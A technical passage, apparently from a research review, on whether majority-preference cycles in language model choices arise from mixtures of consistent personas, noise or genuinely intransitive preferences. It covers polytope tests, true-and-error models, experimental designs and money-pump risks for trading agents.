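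Xiao and colleagues found that prompted personas also vary in free text. They asked each persona to introduce itself three times. Differences between personas explained only 17% to 51% of the variation in language, depending on the model, and the rest came from differences among the same persona's introductions. These figures describe style, and a persona might phrase its introduction differently each time while keeping the same preferences.

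### When the default persona is decided

Suppose an assistant model has a default persona with most of the weight and clear preferences. As shown earlier, that persona rules out a cycle if its weight times its probability of picking the option it prefers exceeds one half in every pair. If the persona follows the Bradley-Terry formula, one large enough gap between neighbouring options suffices.

Suppose the default persona ranks three options abc. If it prefers a to b strongly enough to decide the majority between them alone, it also decides the majority between a and c, because it prefers a to c even more strongly. Option a then beats both of the others, so there is no cycle. Similarly, if it prefers b to c strongly enough, c loses to both a and b. A cycle is therefore possible only if the default persona is close to indifferent between a and b and also between b and c.

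With 80% of the weight, the default persona decides any pair in which it picks its preferred option more than 62.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap above about 0.51. Suppose it scores 50 options 0.2 apart. A set of three can then form a cycle only if both gaps between neighbouring options in the set are 0.2 or 0.4, which is true of 188 of the 19,600 sets, or about 1%.

The actual cycle rate would be lower, because the other personas would also have to disagree with the default in a way that produces a cycle. If the default persona had 95% of the weight, a gap of about 0.11 would decide a pair, so none of the sets could form a cycle. Cycles should therefore be rare in this case, and any that occur should involve options that the default persona finds almost equally good.

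### When the default persona is nearly indifferent

The same assistant may have no clear preference among some options, such as jokes of similar quality. A persona that is exactly indifferent adds nothing to any margin, so the other personas decide every majority, however little weight they have. Whether there is a cycle then depends on the net-weight condition, applied to those other personas alone.

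If an indifferent default persona has 90% of the weight and abc, bca and cab personas share the rest equally, they produce the same weak cycle as in an earlier example, with majorities of about 0.517. A slight preference in the default persona can end this cycle. If the default leans towards the ranking abc and picks a over c more than 51.9% of the time, a beats c. With 60% of the weight, the default would have to pick a over c more than 61.1% of the time to end the cycle. The more weight the default has, the closer to indifference it must be for a cycle to occur.

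A single rare persona can also produce a cycle if it is much more decided than the default and ranks the options in the opposite order. The estimates in the table suggest that Gemma's evil persona would rank about 20% of sets of three in the opposite order to the Assistant. But the persona also needs enough weight. In the earlier example of two graded personas, the more decided one needed between about 20% and 32%. A persona that appears in one answer in a hundred couldn't produce a cycle unless the default was very close to indifferent.

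Cycles are therefore possible in this case. If the default persona were exactly indifferent and the others ranked the options at random, cycles would occur as often as in a random mixture of the other personas alone. That rate ranges from 1.4% for three personas with random weights to 8.8% for very many. Any preference the default persona has will usually reduce the rate.

A cycle of this kind would also be hard to detect. When the majority is 0.517, a researcher would need about 2,400 independent answers to have a 95% chance of identifying the winner of a single pair.

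### When several personas have similar weights

If a researcher prompts several characters equally often and pools their answers, the mixture has no dominant persona. No single persona then has enough weight to prevent a cycle, so whether a cycle occurs depends on the net weights.

For three equally weighted, decided personas with correlations like those in the table, about 3% to 6.5% of sets of three options would form a cycle. Any particular set would probably produce a ranking, but a list of 50 options would contain roughly 600 to 1,300 cyclic sets on average.

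The researcher's prompts may not produce exactly the intended weights, because the default persona, the Assistant, can reappear. In one example from Gilg and colleagues, Gemma received the evil persona's prompt and a question about what makes a meaningful life, but it declined the role and recommended empathy and personal growth. If this happens often, a panel with the same number of prompts for each persona gives the Assistant more weight than planned.

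A base model also lacks a default assistant persona, but having many personas doesn't by itself make cycles common. Its mixture may resemble an electorate more than a small panel, because it has learned from very many authors, many of whom share assumptions about which options are similar. In the election surveys analysed by Barbaro and Kurella, shared assumptions of this kind kept cycles to 0.06% of sets of three options. A base model might produce cycles just as rarely on political questions but much more often on jokes.

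The conversation also affects the weights a base model gives to different personas, since each new detail makes some speakers more plausible. Kang and colleagues propose a *tandem model*, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and an instruction-tuned model picks one. If the second model consistently favoured replies from one kind of speaker, it would increase that persona's weight, and a broad mixture could then behave like an assistant with a clear default persona.

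### The human Moral Machine components

Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture with weights of 59%, 26% and 15% to human answers about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. If each component always followed its own ranking, the largest would decide every majority and no cycle could occur.

This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact weights. Chawla and colleagues estimate the effective number of components at 2.57, with a 95% interval from 2.48 to 2.67. If the largest component's weight fell to 50% and the other two kept their relative sizes, the effective number would be about 2.78, which is outside the interval. The interval assumes their mixture model is correct.

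Graded choices make a cycle possible. Suppose the largest component ranks three people abc with equal score gaps between neighbours. The second, which has roughly the opposite values, ranks them cba with gaps of 4, and the smallest is indifferent. A cycle occurs if the largest component picks the person it prefers from each neighbouring pair about 62% to 71% of the time. For example, if its gaps are 0.7, it does so 67% of the time. In the resulting cycle, b beats a and c beats b with probability 0.526 each, and a beats c with probability 0.548.

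The majority ranking is abc if the largest component is more decided than this, and cba if it is less decided, because the second component then outweighs it. Rotated orders give a similar result. If the two smaller components always follow the rankings bca and cab, a cycle occurs only if the largest picks its preferred person from neighbouring pairs about 59% to 70% of the time.

Cycles should therefore not occur where the largest component has a clear preference, such as between a child and a criminal. They are possible among people whose protection it scores almost equally. Finding out whether any occur would require the fitted scores and coin-flip rates of all three components, as well as their weights.

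### Data that would measure the rate

None of these studies counts majority cycles over a mixture whose personas and weights are known. Gilg and colleagues have the preferences of seven personas but no natural weights for them. Chawla and colleagues have weights, but only for components they inferred from pooled choices.

A researcher could use the seven existing sets of scores to find how dominant the Assistant must be before cycles disappear. This would involve assigning weights to the personas, working out the choice probability for each pair of tasks, counting the cyclic sets of three tasks, and repeating the process for many possible weights. The calculation wouldn't need the bell-curve assumption behind the table because it would use the actual scores.

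The moral ratings that Xiao and colleagues collected could also be used to check for cycles. Each persona's ratings rank the 131 scenarios, with ties, and counting the preferences between each pair of scenarios across the 1,144 personas would give a majority relation. A five-point scale would leave many ties, especially for models that used only one or two of the ratings, so the result would be more informative for some models than others.

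Both calculations would assume that a persona's fitted scores or ratings predict its choices between pairs. An experiment could check this by drawing a persona prompt at random, with known probabilities, for each forced choice and comparing the pooled majorities with the predicted ones. If there are seven equally likely personas, and each always makes the same choice from a given pair, the closest possible majority is four to three. About 130 answers per pair would then give at least a 95% chance of identifying that pair's winner.

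The weights in an unprompted model are harder to estimate. A researcher would need many separate runs and would have to have the same persona answer all three pairs in each run, to reveal its whole ranking. The share of runs with each ranking would then estimate that ranking's weight. Asking the three questions in one conversation might keep the persona constant, but the model could also adjust its later answers to be consistent with its earlier ones.

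## How can persona mixing be told apart from noise and from intransitive preferences?

A majority cycle in a model's answers could come from several consistent personas, from preferences that are themselves circular, or from noise (random errors and coin flips). Knowing which option beats which isn't enough to separate these explanations. The sizes of the choice probabilities can sometimes rule out a mixture of rankings, but evidence for a mixture requires looking at which answers occur together.

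### What majorities alone cannot show

*A Non-Parametric Test of Stochastic Preferences* (Smeulders, Regenwetter and Spieksma) cites McGarvey's 1953 theorem that any pattern of majorities, however many cycles it contains, can arise from some mixture of consistent rankings.

We can build such a mixture one pair at a time. To make a beat b, we give equal weight to two rankings. The first ranking has a, then b, then the remaining options in any order. The second has those remaining options in reverse order, then a, then b. Both rankings put a above b, but they disagree about every other pair, so together they create this majority without affecting any other. Repeating this for each pair produces the whole pattern.

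The construction takes n(n − 1) rankings for n options. If the rankings have equal weights, every pairwise majority is 1/2 + 1/(n(n − 1)). For a cycle of three options, the construction gives the rankings abc, bca and cab twice each, with majorities of two thirds. The majorities fall to 0.55 with five options and about 0.5004 with 50.

The weights can also differ between pairs, so a mixture can exactly match any set of choice probabilities whose absolute margins sum to at most 1. If all the probabilities are close enough to one half, no pattern among them can rule out a mixture of personas.

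### The triangle inequality

Larger probabilities can rule one out. As shown earlier, the three probabilities around a cycle must add up to between 1 and 2 in any mixture of rankings. Since p(c,a) = 1 − p(a,c), the upper limit is equivalent to the *triangle inequality*:

p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1.

The lower limit is the same inequality applied to the reverse cycle.

| p(a,b), p(b,c), p(c,a) | Sum | Majority relation | Possible for a mixture of rankings? |
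|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.50 | All tied | Yes |
| 0.60, 0.65, 0.55 | 1.80 | Cycle | Yes |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 2.01 | Cycle | No, but only just |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 2.10 | Ranking abc | No |

The figures in the bottom row are those of the adviser Jim considered moving to, whose choices would pass a check for cycles.

The limits apply to the true probabilities, so a sample can exceed them by chance. If abc, bca and cab have equal weights, the true sum is exactly 2, and about half of all large samples give a sum above 2. With Jim's 30 answers per pair, an observed sum of 2.10 is less than one standard error above the limit. An 80% chance of detecting a true sum of 2.10 would require roughly 240 independent answers per pair, and a true sum of 2.01 would require about 41,000.

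Passing the triangle inequality test is weak evidence for personas. A chooser with circular preferences who errs on a fraction e of answers has a sum of 3(1 − e), which is within the limit whenever e is at least one third. Pure coin flips give a sum of 1.50, in the middle of the permitted range, so the test cannot distinguish them from a mixture.

### More than three options

With three options, the choice probabilities for the three pairs are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Six of the cube's eight corners correspond to rankings and the other two to cycles. Mixtures of rankings fill the shape whose corners are the six rankings, which is the cube with the two cyclic corners sliced off. With more options, the equivalent shape has one dimension for each pair and one corner for each ranking. Mathematicians call this shape the *linear ordering polytope*. A mixture of rankings can produce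 a set of choice probabilities exactly when the corresponding point lies inside the polytope or on its surface.

With five options, the polytope has ten dimensions and 120 corners. Each of the ten sets of three options has two triangle inequalities, making 20 in total. Regenwetter and colleagues use the known result that, for up to five options, some mixture of rankings produces a set of choice probabilities if and only if they satisfy every triangle inequality.

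With six options, satisfying the triangle inequalities no longer guarantees that a mix of personas, each with a consistent ranking, could produce the choices. Suppose a is paired with x, b with y and c with z. Each of x, y and z always beats the two of a, b and c that aren't its partner, and every other choice is 50-50. All the triangle inequalities hold. But a persona that ranked a above x and b above y would also have to rank x above b and y above a, which creates a cycle. The same is true for any two of the pairs, so each persona can rank at most one of a, b and c above its partner. The probabilities that a beats x, b beats y and c beats z can therefore add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.5.

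Describing the polytope with inequalities soon becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Smeulders and colleagues report that with eight options it has more than 480 million flat faces, each corresponding to an inequality, and that nobody has a complete list for more than eight.

Another approach is to search directly for a mixture of rankings that fits the observed choices. A program starts with a small set of rankings and assigns each a weight, keeping the total weight as small as possible while giving every pair at least its observed choice probability in each direction. If the total is 1, the weighted rankings are a mixture that fits. Otherwise, the program looks for a ranking that would reduce the total, adds it and tries again. If no such ranking exists and the total is still above 1, no mixture fits. This method avoids listing all the rankings, though finding the best one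 to add is computationally hard.

Smeulders and colleagues tested the program with 20 options. It rejected random choice probabilities in about six seconds on average. Confirming a mixture took an average of 32 seconds when the probabilities came from 20 rankings, but nearly 21 minutes when they came from five. Mixtures of few rankings lie closer to the polytope's surface, where fewer combinations of rankings fit. A mixture of few personas therefore takes longer to confirm. It is also the most vulnerable to sampling error, because the program treats observed shares as exact probabilities, and a small error can move a point near the surface outside the polytope.

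A mixture of single-peaked rankings is much easier to check. Smeulders and colleagues prove that such a mixture fits exactly when the options can be placed on a line so that, whenever j lies between i and k,

p(i,j) ≤ p(i,k).

A persona that prefers i to j must have its favourite on i's side of j, so it also prefers i to k, which lies beyond j. The proof that the condition is sufficient also shows how to build the mixture. A computer can check the condition quickly even if nobody knows the right order of the options in advance.

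The snack choices discussed earlier pass this test with KitKat in the middle of the line. People chose M&M's over KitKat 16% of the time and over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. They chose Fruit Snacks over KitKat 39% of the time and over M&M's 42% of the time. A single-peaked mixture can produce these figures, but the mixture described earlier fits them equally well and isn't single-peaked on any line. Pairwise choices can therefore show that a type of mixture is possible without showing that it is the real one.

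### When some comparisons are harder than others

Choice probabilities can fall outside the polytope even if no persona has circular preferences. The 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 pattern could come from a single persona that ranks a over b over c but finds a and c hard to compare. It would choose a over b and b over c 90% of the time, but a over c only 70% of the time. Si gives the example of laptops, which are easy to compare if they differ only in colour but hard to compare if they differ in operating system, speed and storage.

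Si shows that allowing for such differences in difficulty raises the limit on the sum from 2 to 2.5. A persona with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of a cycle's three steps. If it chooses the option it ranks higher at least half the time on each pair, the steps it agrees with contribute at most 1 each and the remaining step at most 0.5. A sum above 2.5 would therefore require circular preferences in at least some of the answers. Three equal majorities would each have to be above about 0.833 to exceed this limit.

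When p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) sum to between 2 and 2.5, we can sometimes tell which pair is hardest to compare, if it is the same pair for every persona. If that pair is a and b, 2p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) can't exceed 3. For example, if the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30, this weighted sum is 3.15, so a and b can't be the hardest pair. The same calculation rules out b and c, leaving a and c.

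Graded personas with a more uniform kind of noise don't raise the limit. Si proves that, for up to six options, mixing personas that all satisfy strong stochastic transitivity produces nothing that a mix of deterministic personas couldn't. With seven options, a single graded persona can fall outside the polytope. In Si's example, the persona almost always chooses the higher-ranked of two options when they are at least three places apart in its ranking, but only slightly more than half the time when they are closer. Bradley-Terry personas never fall outside the polytope, because a mixture of rankings can always reproduce their pairwise choices.

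Si also applied these limits to two existing experiments, one on choices between snacks and one on judgments of which images looked more alike. In both, the pooled choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, and differences between people explained the choices better than differences in difficulty did.

### What the polytope test found in people

Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether choices in earlier studies of intransitivity could have come from mixtures of rankings. The choice probabilities that such mixtures can produce form a polytope. When the data fall outside it, the best-fitting mixture lies on its surface, so an ordinary chi-square test gives the wrong p-values. The correct reference distribution is a weighted average of chi-square distributions, with weights that depend on the polytope's shape near the best-fitting point.

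Regenwetter and colleagues first reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled the choices of different participants. Only 12 lay outside the polytope, and only four of those were significantly outside it at the 5% level, about as many as false alarms alone could produce. The researchers put little weight on this result because the test assumes independent answers, but some of the studies asked related questions in succession or let participants go back and change earlier choices.

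Regenwetter and colleagues then looked at individuals. Tversky's main experiment had eight participants, chosen from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices. Six of the eight had choice shares outside the polytope, but only one violation was significant. In a separate study of gray jays, four of 12 birds showed significant violations.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students who were not selected for intransitivity. The students chose between pairs of gambles from three sets of five: modern versions of Tversky's gambles, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as films and coffee. Each student saw every pair within a set 20 times. Two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the model significantly, both from the same student. The paper's text reports 23 data sets inside the polytope, but its results table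 shows 36.

Counting cycles alone would not have singled out the data sets that failed the test. For each data set, the researchers combined the students' first choices from every pair, then their second choices, and so on, and counted the cycles of three across all 20 rounds. The two data sets with significant violations had 29 and 46 cycles. Twelve data sets that passed the test had more than 29, and one of them had 55.

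These high counts also show that a good fit to the model can't always rule out random choice. Twenty rounds of five gambles contain 200 sets of three, so a student who flipped a coin for every choice would produce about 50 cycles. One student's choices between the gambles of equal value produced 49 cycles and still fit the model perfectly, so those choices could have come from many consistent rankings or from no preferences at all.

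The test detects many departures from a mixture. In simulations, it rejected 76.6% of 1,000 sets of choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the polytope. But it cannot detect coin flips or a mixture of opposite circular preferences at any sample size, because their choice probabilities lie inside the polytope.

### Answers that share a state of mind

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, argued that researchers should analyse whole rounds of answers. Suppose a participant answers all three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In one example, every round is consistent, with 33 rounds following the ranking abc, 33 following cab and 34 following bca. In another, every round is circular, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a in 66 rounds, and all three results reversed in the other 34. Yet the share for each pair is almost the same in both examples,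 about two thirds, and both satisfy the triangle inequality.

Regenwetter and colleagues assume that the participant draws a new ranking for every answer and never makes an error. Birnbaum prefers a *true-and-error model*, in which the participant keeps the same preferences throughout a round but sometimes chooses against them by mistake. The preferences may be circular and may change between rounds. Errors are independent of one another.

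Asking the same question twice in a round reveals the error rate. If a participant makes errors on a fraction e of answers, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if 18% of repeated answers differ, the error rate is 10%.

An invented data set in Birnbaum's paper shows why the choice of model matters. In it, a beats b in 79.5% of 200 rounds, b beats c in 60% and c beats a in 59.5%. These shares add up to 1.99, so they satisfy the triangle inequality, which allows a sum of up to 2. But the complete cycle appears in 71 rounds, when about 55 would be expected if the answers were independent. The true-and-error model fits well if the participant has circular preferences in 66% of rounds and the ranking acb in the other 34%, with errors on about 20% of answers. No version of the model without circular preferences fits.

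Birnbaum also found signs that real answers aren't independent. In an earlier experiment, 327 people made each of ten choices twice, and their two answers agreed far more often than independent answers would. This is unsurprising in pooled data, since different people have different preferences. Data from individuals are more relevant. For 15 of the 18 students tested by Regenwetter and colleagues, rounds close together in time resembled each other more than rounds further apart, as if the students' preferences had drifted during the session.

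One of those students may have had circular preferences over four gambles. The student chose c over b in 80% of rounds, d over c in 85%, e over d in 90% and b over e in 80%. These rates add up to 3.35, above the limit of 3 for a cycle of four, although the polytope test did not find a significant violation. The full cycle appeared in 12 of 20 rounds. A mixture of rankings with independent answers would produce it in at most (3/4)⁴, or 31.6%, of rounds. Birnbaum puts the probability of 12 or more such rounds at 0.008 but warns that the result could be a coincidence, since there were five ways to choose four of the five gambles.

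In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the independence assumption against this paper and Birnbaum's 2012 follow-up. They reported that the students' data passed an established test of independence. In their simulations, Birnbaum's newer tests had unpredictable false-alarm rates, which depended on the choice probabilities and even on how the researcher coded the data. They also found that the results did not replicate within participants.

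The two sides disagree more about method than about how common intransitive preferences are. Birnbaum accepts that the evidence for such preferences is weak, and estimates that about 1% of participants in the earlier experiment were truly intransitive. Among the 183 most consistent participants, 77% shared one ranking and 9% had its exact reverse.

For language models, the dispute is about how long a persona lasts. The assumption made by Regenwetter and colleagues fits if the model can switch personas between answers, while Birnbaum's fits if a persona persists through a conversation. Experiments on people had to rely on an assumption here, but researchers can test a language model by comparing its answers within one shared context to its answers in fresh contexts, which contain none of the earlier text.

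### Starting with separate contexts

The experiment could begin by asking each question many times in fresh contexts, with the same prompt except for the order of the options, which is balanced. This gives independent answers and an estimate of every choice probability.

The researcher can then check whether the majorities are transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test whose null hypothesis is that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so rejecting the null is positive evidence that the majorities are transitive. Most other tests take transitivity as the null, so finding no violation in a small sample proves little.

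Suppose the sample ranks three options in the order a, b, c. Reversing either the result between a and c or both of the other results would produce a cycle. Toyoda measures how strongly the data contradict each possibility and keeps the smaller value. The test statistic is the smallest of these values across all sets of three options, and its threshold at the 5% level is about 4.23. If a cycle would require reversing only one result, a split of 61 to 39 in 100 answers gives a value above the threshold, but 60 to 40 doesn't.

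Using the weakest set of three protects against false positives on long lists of options. Toyoda proves that the false-positive rate approaches 5% as the number of answers per pair grows, however many options there are. A long list makes transitivity harder to confirm, because one close result in the wrong place is enough to prevent rejection of the null hypothesis.

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that there is no majority cycle, but the answers may still come from several personas, since many mixtures have transitive majorities. If the test doesn't reject, there may be a cycle, a tie or too little data. Near-even choices also produce many false cycles.

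The next step is to check whether a mixture of rankings could have produced the choice probabilities. For up to five options, this can be done with the triangle inequalities, and for longer lists, with a computer search. Chawla and colleagues instead tested whether a single ranking with uniform noise could explain the choices.

### Asking all the pairs in one context

The researcher then asks about all the pairs in one context and repeats this in many fresh contexts. For each set of three options, the *cycle rate* is the share of these contexts in which the three answers form a cycle. The researcher compares it with the rate expected if the answers were independent, which is pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r), where p, q and r are the three probabilities around the cycle, estimated from the separate contexts.

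The table shows what different sources of answers would produce if the same persona, or the same circular preference, lasted for a whole context.

| Source of the answers | Probability of each step in the cycle | Cycle rate, separate contexts | Cycle rate, one context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas abc, bca and cab, no errors | 0.67 | 33% | 0% |
| The same personas, with errors on 10% of answers | 0.63 | 30% | 9% |
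| One circular preference, with errors on a third of answers | 0.67 | 33% | 33% |
| Opposite circular preferences in two thirds and one third of contexts, no errors | 0.67 | 33% | 100% |
| Personas abc and cba with equal weights, no errors | 0.50 | 25% | 0% |
| Coin flips | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |

Three of the rows have the same choice probabilities, so no test on answers given in separate contexts could tell them apart. When the answers share a context, the cycle rates are 0%, 33% and 100%. The comparison also distinguishes two opposed personas from coin flips, even though neither produces a majority cycle.

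If the cycle rate falls a lot when answers share a context, this suggests that consistent personas persist through the context. An increase suggests that the model's preferences are circular but vary from one context to the next. If the rate stays the same, the model may have one ranking with some noise, one circular preference with some noise, or no preference at all. It may also switch personas between answers within a context.

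Cycles can occur in a shared context even if no persona has circular preferences. A consistent persona that makes errors on a fraction e of answers produces a cycle in e(1 − e) of contexts, which is half the rate at which its answers to a repeated question differ. If 18% of repeated answers differ, errors should produce cycles in about 9% of contexts. A much higher cycle rate would suggest circular preferences, provided the error rate is similar for every pair.

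If error rates vary between pairs of options, the researcher needs to estimate each one. A persona that chose a over b and b over c 90% of the time, but a over c only 70% of the time, would produce a cycle in 25% of contexts despite its consistent ranking.

### Consistency from copying

A model that gives consistent answers in one context may not have a stable persona, because it may be repeating its earlier answers or avoiding contradicting them. Suppose a model answers the first two questions independently. If those answers imply an answer to the third by transitivity, it gives that answer, and otherwise it chooses each option at its usual rate. Its cycle rate would be 0%, the same as for the three personas in the top row of the table.

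Varying the order of the questions and comparing a pair's results when it comes first and last would distinguish a model with persistent personas from one that only avoids contradicting its earlier answers. Suppose that in separate contexts the model picks a over b, b over c, and c over a two thirds of the time each. When the three questions share a context and the one about c and a comes last, a model with persistent personas still picks c over a 67% of the time. A model that only avoids contradictions does so 41% of the time, because it often has to pick a after choosing a over b and b over c.

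Contexts in which the first two answers don't settle the third are also informative. In these, b has either beaten both a and c, which identifies the persona bca, or lost to both, which identifies cab. Both personas rank c above a, so persistent personas would always pick c, while a model that only avoids contradictions would pick it 67% of the time.

Copying also distorts the estimate of the error rate. If a model repeats its earlier answer whenever a question is repeated, its answers seem free of errors, and a cycle that arose by chance appears twice and looks like a stable circular preference. Changing the wording or the order of the options makes literal copying harder, but the model can still refer back to what it chose.

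With a language model, the researcher can avoid the problem by duplicating the context. The model first writes a short text, such as its opinion on a related subject, and the researcher then asks each question in a separate copy of that context, so no copy contains an earlier answer. The researcher measures the cycle rate by repeating the process with many different opening texts, and the error rate by asking the same question in two copies. The model can't have lowered either rate by reusing its earlier answers.

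If the cycle rate is low across copies, the opening has probably settled which persona answers. If it is low only in an ordinary conversation, the consistency came from the earlier answers. Personas could still be involved, because the model's first choice may settle which character it goes on to play, just as Kang and colleagues think each new detail in a conversation narrows down the speaker. In that case, a choice between a and b should help predict choices between unrelated options that the same character would care about. Merely avoiding contradictions wouldn't produce this link.

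### Fixing the persona

The last stage repeats the separate-context and shared-context experiments with prompts that each assign the model a single persona. If persona mixing caused the original cycle, the cycle should disappear under each prompt, and the majorities should form a ranking. The cycle rate should also be about the same in separate and shared contexts, since the same persona answers in both.

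A cycle that disappears under persona prompts isn't conclusive evidence of persona mixing, because the prompts can also give the model preferences it didn't have before. The evidence would be stronger if a weighted average of the prompted personas' choice probabilities reproduced the unprompted model's probabilities. The researcher should estimate the weights from some pairs of options and check them on others, because with enough personas, some set of weights could fit a short list of pairs by chance.

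If the cycle remains under a persona prompt, the prompt may not have isolated one persona, as can happen with a short description. If the cycle rate is lower in shared contexts than in separate ones, and the researcher has ruled out copying, this suggests that a mixture remains. If the rate is no lower in shared contexts and is higher than the estimated errors can explain, the prompted persona itself probably has circular preferences.

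## What does a majority cycle say about a model's preferences?

A majority cycle shows that no single ranking matches the model's more frequent choice in every pair. It doesn't show whether the model has one ranking, several or none, because the same cycle is compatible with all three. The answer affects whether it makes sense to talk about what the model prefers, and how easily someone could exploit a system that acts on its choices.

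### One ranking, several or none

The simplest interpretation is that the model has one ranking and makes errors. If the errors favour neither option, the cycle must come from too small a sample or from a bias such as option order. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) point out in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* that a single ranking can also produce a true majority cycle if the errors favour one option. For example, a model might rank three cities by population in the order a, b, c but pick c over a 60% of the time because its training text contained a misleading comparison of those two.

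A second interpretation is that the model has several coherent rankings rather than one. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts", whose decisions are more like votes than like one person's deliberation. If they are right, the question "does the model prefer a to b?" can be answered only with a percentage, not with yes or no. Having several rankings could even be desirable. Wasson and colleagues cite an argument by Haas and colleagues that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments at once.

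However, Wasson and colleagues found little sign of such a mixture in their data. Of the 60 sets of choices (twelve for each of five models), 36 had majority preferences that formed a ranking, but only 13 could have come from a mixture of rankings. The other 47 sets also count against the simplest single-ranking models, because a mixture of rankings can reproduce any choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In those sets, some pairs may have been harder to compare than others, or the preferences may have been circular.

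A single ranking described the model's choices well in eight of the 60 sets, where the model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. Six of those eight sets came from GPT-5.2.

A cycle may also come from the counting rule, even when no chooser has cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues take this view of many apparent cycles in human choices. Treating the majority choice as the preferred one is a convention. If "preferred" meant "chosen more than two thirds of the time", a mixture of rankings could never produce a cycle of three options, though many pairs would then have no preferred option.

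This interpretation is compatible with the model having several rankings, but it is incomplete if the system acts on the majority preference. A model that answers immediately under greedy decoding always picks the majority's choice, so when the majority preferences form a cycle, the model's choices do too, even if none of its personas has circular preferences.

### A persona that switches attributes

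The remaining possibility is that a persona is itself intransitive. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a reasonable-looking rule that produces intransitive preferences. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than three points, the employer picks the higher scorer. Otherwise, the employer picks the more experienced applicant.

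Suppose an employer is comparing three applicants: a has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, b has 123 and four years, and c has 126 and two years. The employer picks a over b and b over c on experience, because the IQs in each pair differ by only three points. But the IQs of a and c differ by six points, so the employer picks c over a for the higher IQ. The employer follows the same rule throughout and makes no errors, yet the preferences form a cycle.

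Tversky designed his gambles to encourage this kind of switching. They ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, and each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. Participants saw the chances as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Six of the eight participants had intransitive majority choices. They tended to pick the larger prize when the gambles were adjacent and the better chance when they were far apart. One participant explained his choices this way, but wasn't sure whether they could be intransitive.

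The choice probabilities alone are less conclusive. The first participant chose each gamble over the next one on the list between 75% and 85% of the time, and the last over the first 85% of the time. These five shares add up to 4.10. The limit for a mixture of rankings is 4, and the excess is well within sampling error. Regenwetter and colleagues report that a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne found a statistically significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity for only one participant.

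Researchers still disagree about how common intransitive preferences are. According to *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020), early replications supported Tversky, but later research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people show the intransitive pattern predicted by the priority heuristic, a variant of Tversky's rule.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to argue that circular preferences exist. People usually decide slowly when they are nearly indifferent, so cycles caused by noise should include some slow decisions. In two earlier experiments on choices between lotteries, 54% and 90% of the intransitive patterns consisted entirely of fast decisions. Fast decisions alone don't rule out a mixture, because someone who switched between several firm rankings could also decide quickly. But they argue that their full method,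 which combines response times with choice frequencies, rules out mixtures too. This method would be hard to apply to a language model that answers with one token, because the model does about as much computation for one pair as for any other.

A persona can also have circular preferences without ignoring any attribute. Tversky considered choosers who compare two options on each attribute separately and then add up the advantages. He proved that with three or more attributes, their choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage counts in proportion to its size. If a persona that chooses this way gives large differences more or less than proportional weight, some set of options will produce a cycle.

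By contrast, a chooser who gives each option a total score before comparing them can't produce a cycle. Tversky suggested that people are more likely to score options this way when they see them one at a time. Forced choice puts both options in the same prompt, which may encourage a model to compare them attribute by attribute. A researcher could check this by asking the model to rate each option in a separate conversation. If the cycle disappears, side-by-side comparison may have caused it, but averaging the ratings of several personas would also remove a cycle.

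### Can a trader exploit the cycle?

The money pump described earlier is a practical concern if people let language models trade or negotiate for them. Buchanan and Foster (2026) warn in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a counterparty could use a model's cycle to take money from the person the model represents.

Suppose three equally weighted personas have the rankings abc, bca and cab. The system holds one of the options, and a trader repeatedly offers to replace it, for a fee, with the option the majority prefers. The trader offers a when the system holds b, c when it holds a, and b when it holds c. The fee is always smaller than the value a persona places on getting an option it prefers.

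| How the system decides | Offers it accepts | Average fees after 300 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the personas | All | 300 |
| New persona for each offer | Two thirds | 200 |
| Same persona throughout | At most two in total | 1 |
| Same persona throughout, with circular preferences | All | 300 |

The majority voter returns to its original option after every three swaps and has paid three fees. All three personas would consider this worse than refusing every offer. A system that draws a new persona each time loses money more slowly, because one persona in three rejects each offer.

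A fixed persona with a consistent ranking soon stops trading. The abc persona, for example, swaps c for b and b for a, and then refuses to swap a for c. It pays two fees if it starts with c, one if it starts with b and none if it starts with a. Each swap gives it something it prefers, so these fees aren't a loss in the same sense.

A system can keep losing money even without a cycle. Suppose there are only two options, a and b, and the system draws a new persona for each offer, equally likely to prefer a or b. If a trader always offers the option the system doesn't hold, the system accepts half the time and pays an average of 150 fees over 300 offers. Two options can't form a cycle, so the loss comes from changing personas between offers.

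More generally, if the system picks a over b with probability p, it accepts a share 2p(1 − p) of these offers in the long run. Even at p = 0.95, it accepts 9.5% of them. The same formula applies to a single persona that makes independent errors, so a steady loss of this kind is evidence that the answers vary but doesn't show why.

Taking a majority vote among several sampled answers can reduce the share of swaps a system accepts, but it raises that share when the majority preferences form a cycle. If the system picks a over b 60% of the time, it accepts 48% of swaps using single answers, but only about 4% using the majority of 101 answers. With the three rotated personas, a vote among 11 answers raises the acceptance rate from 67% to 88%, because it reproduces the cycle more reliably.

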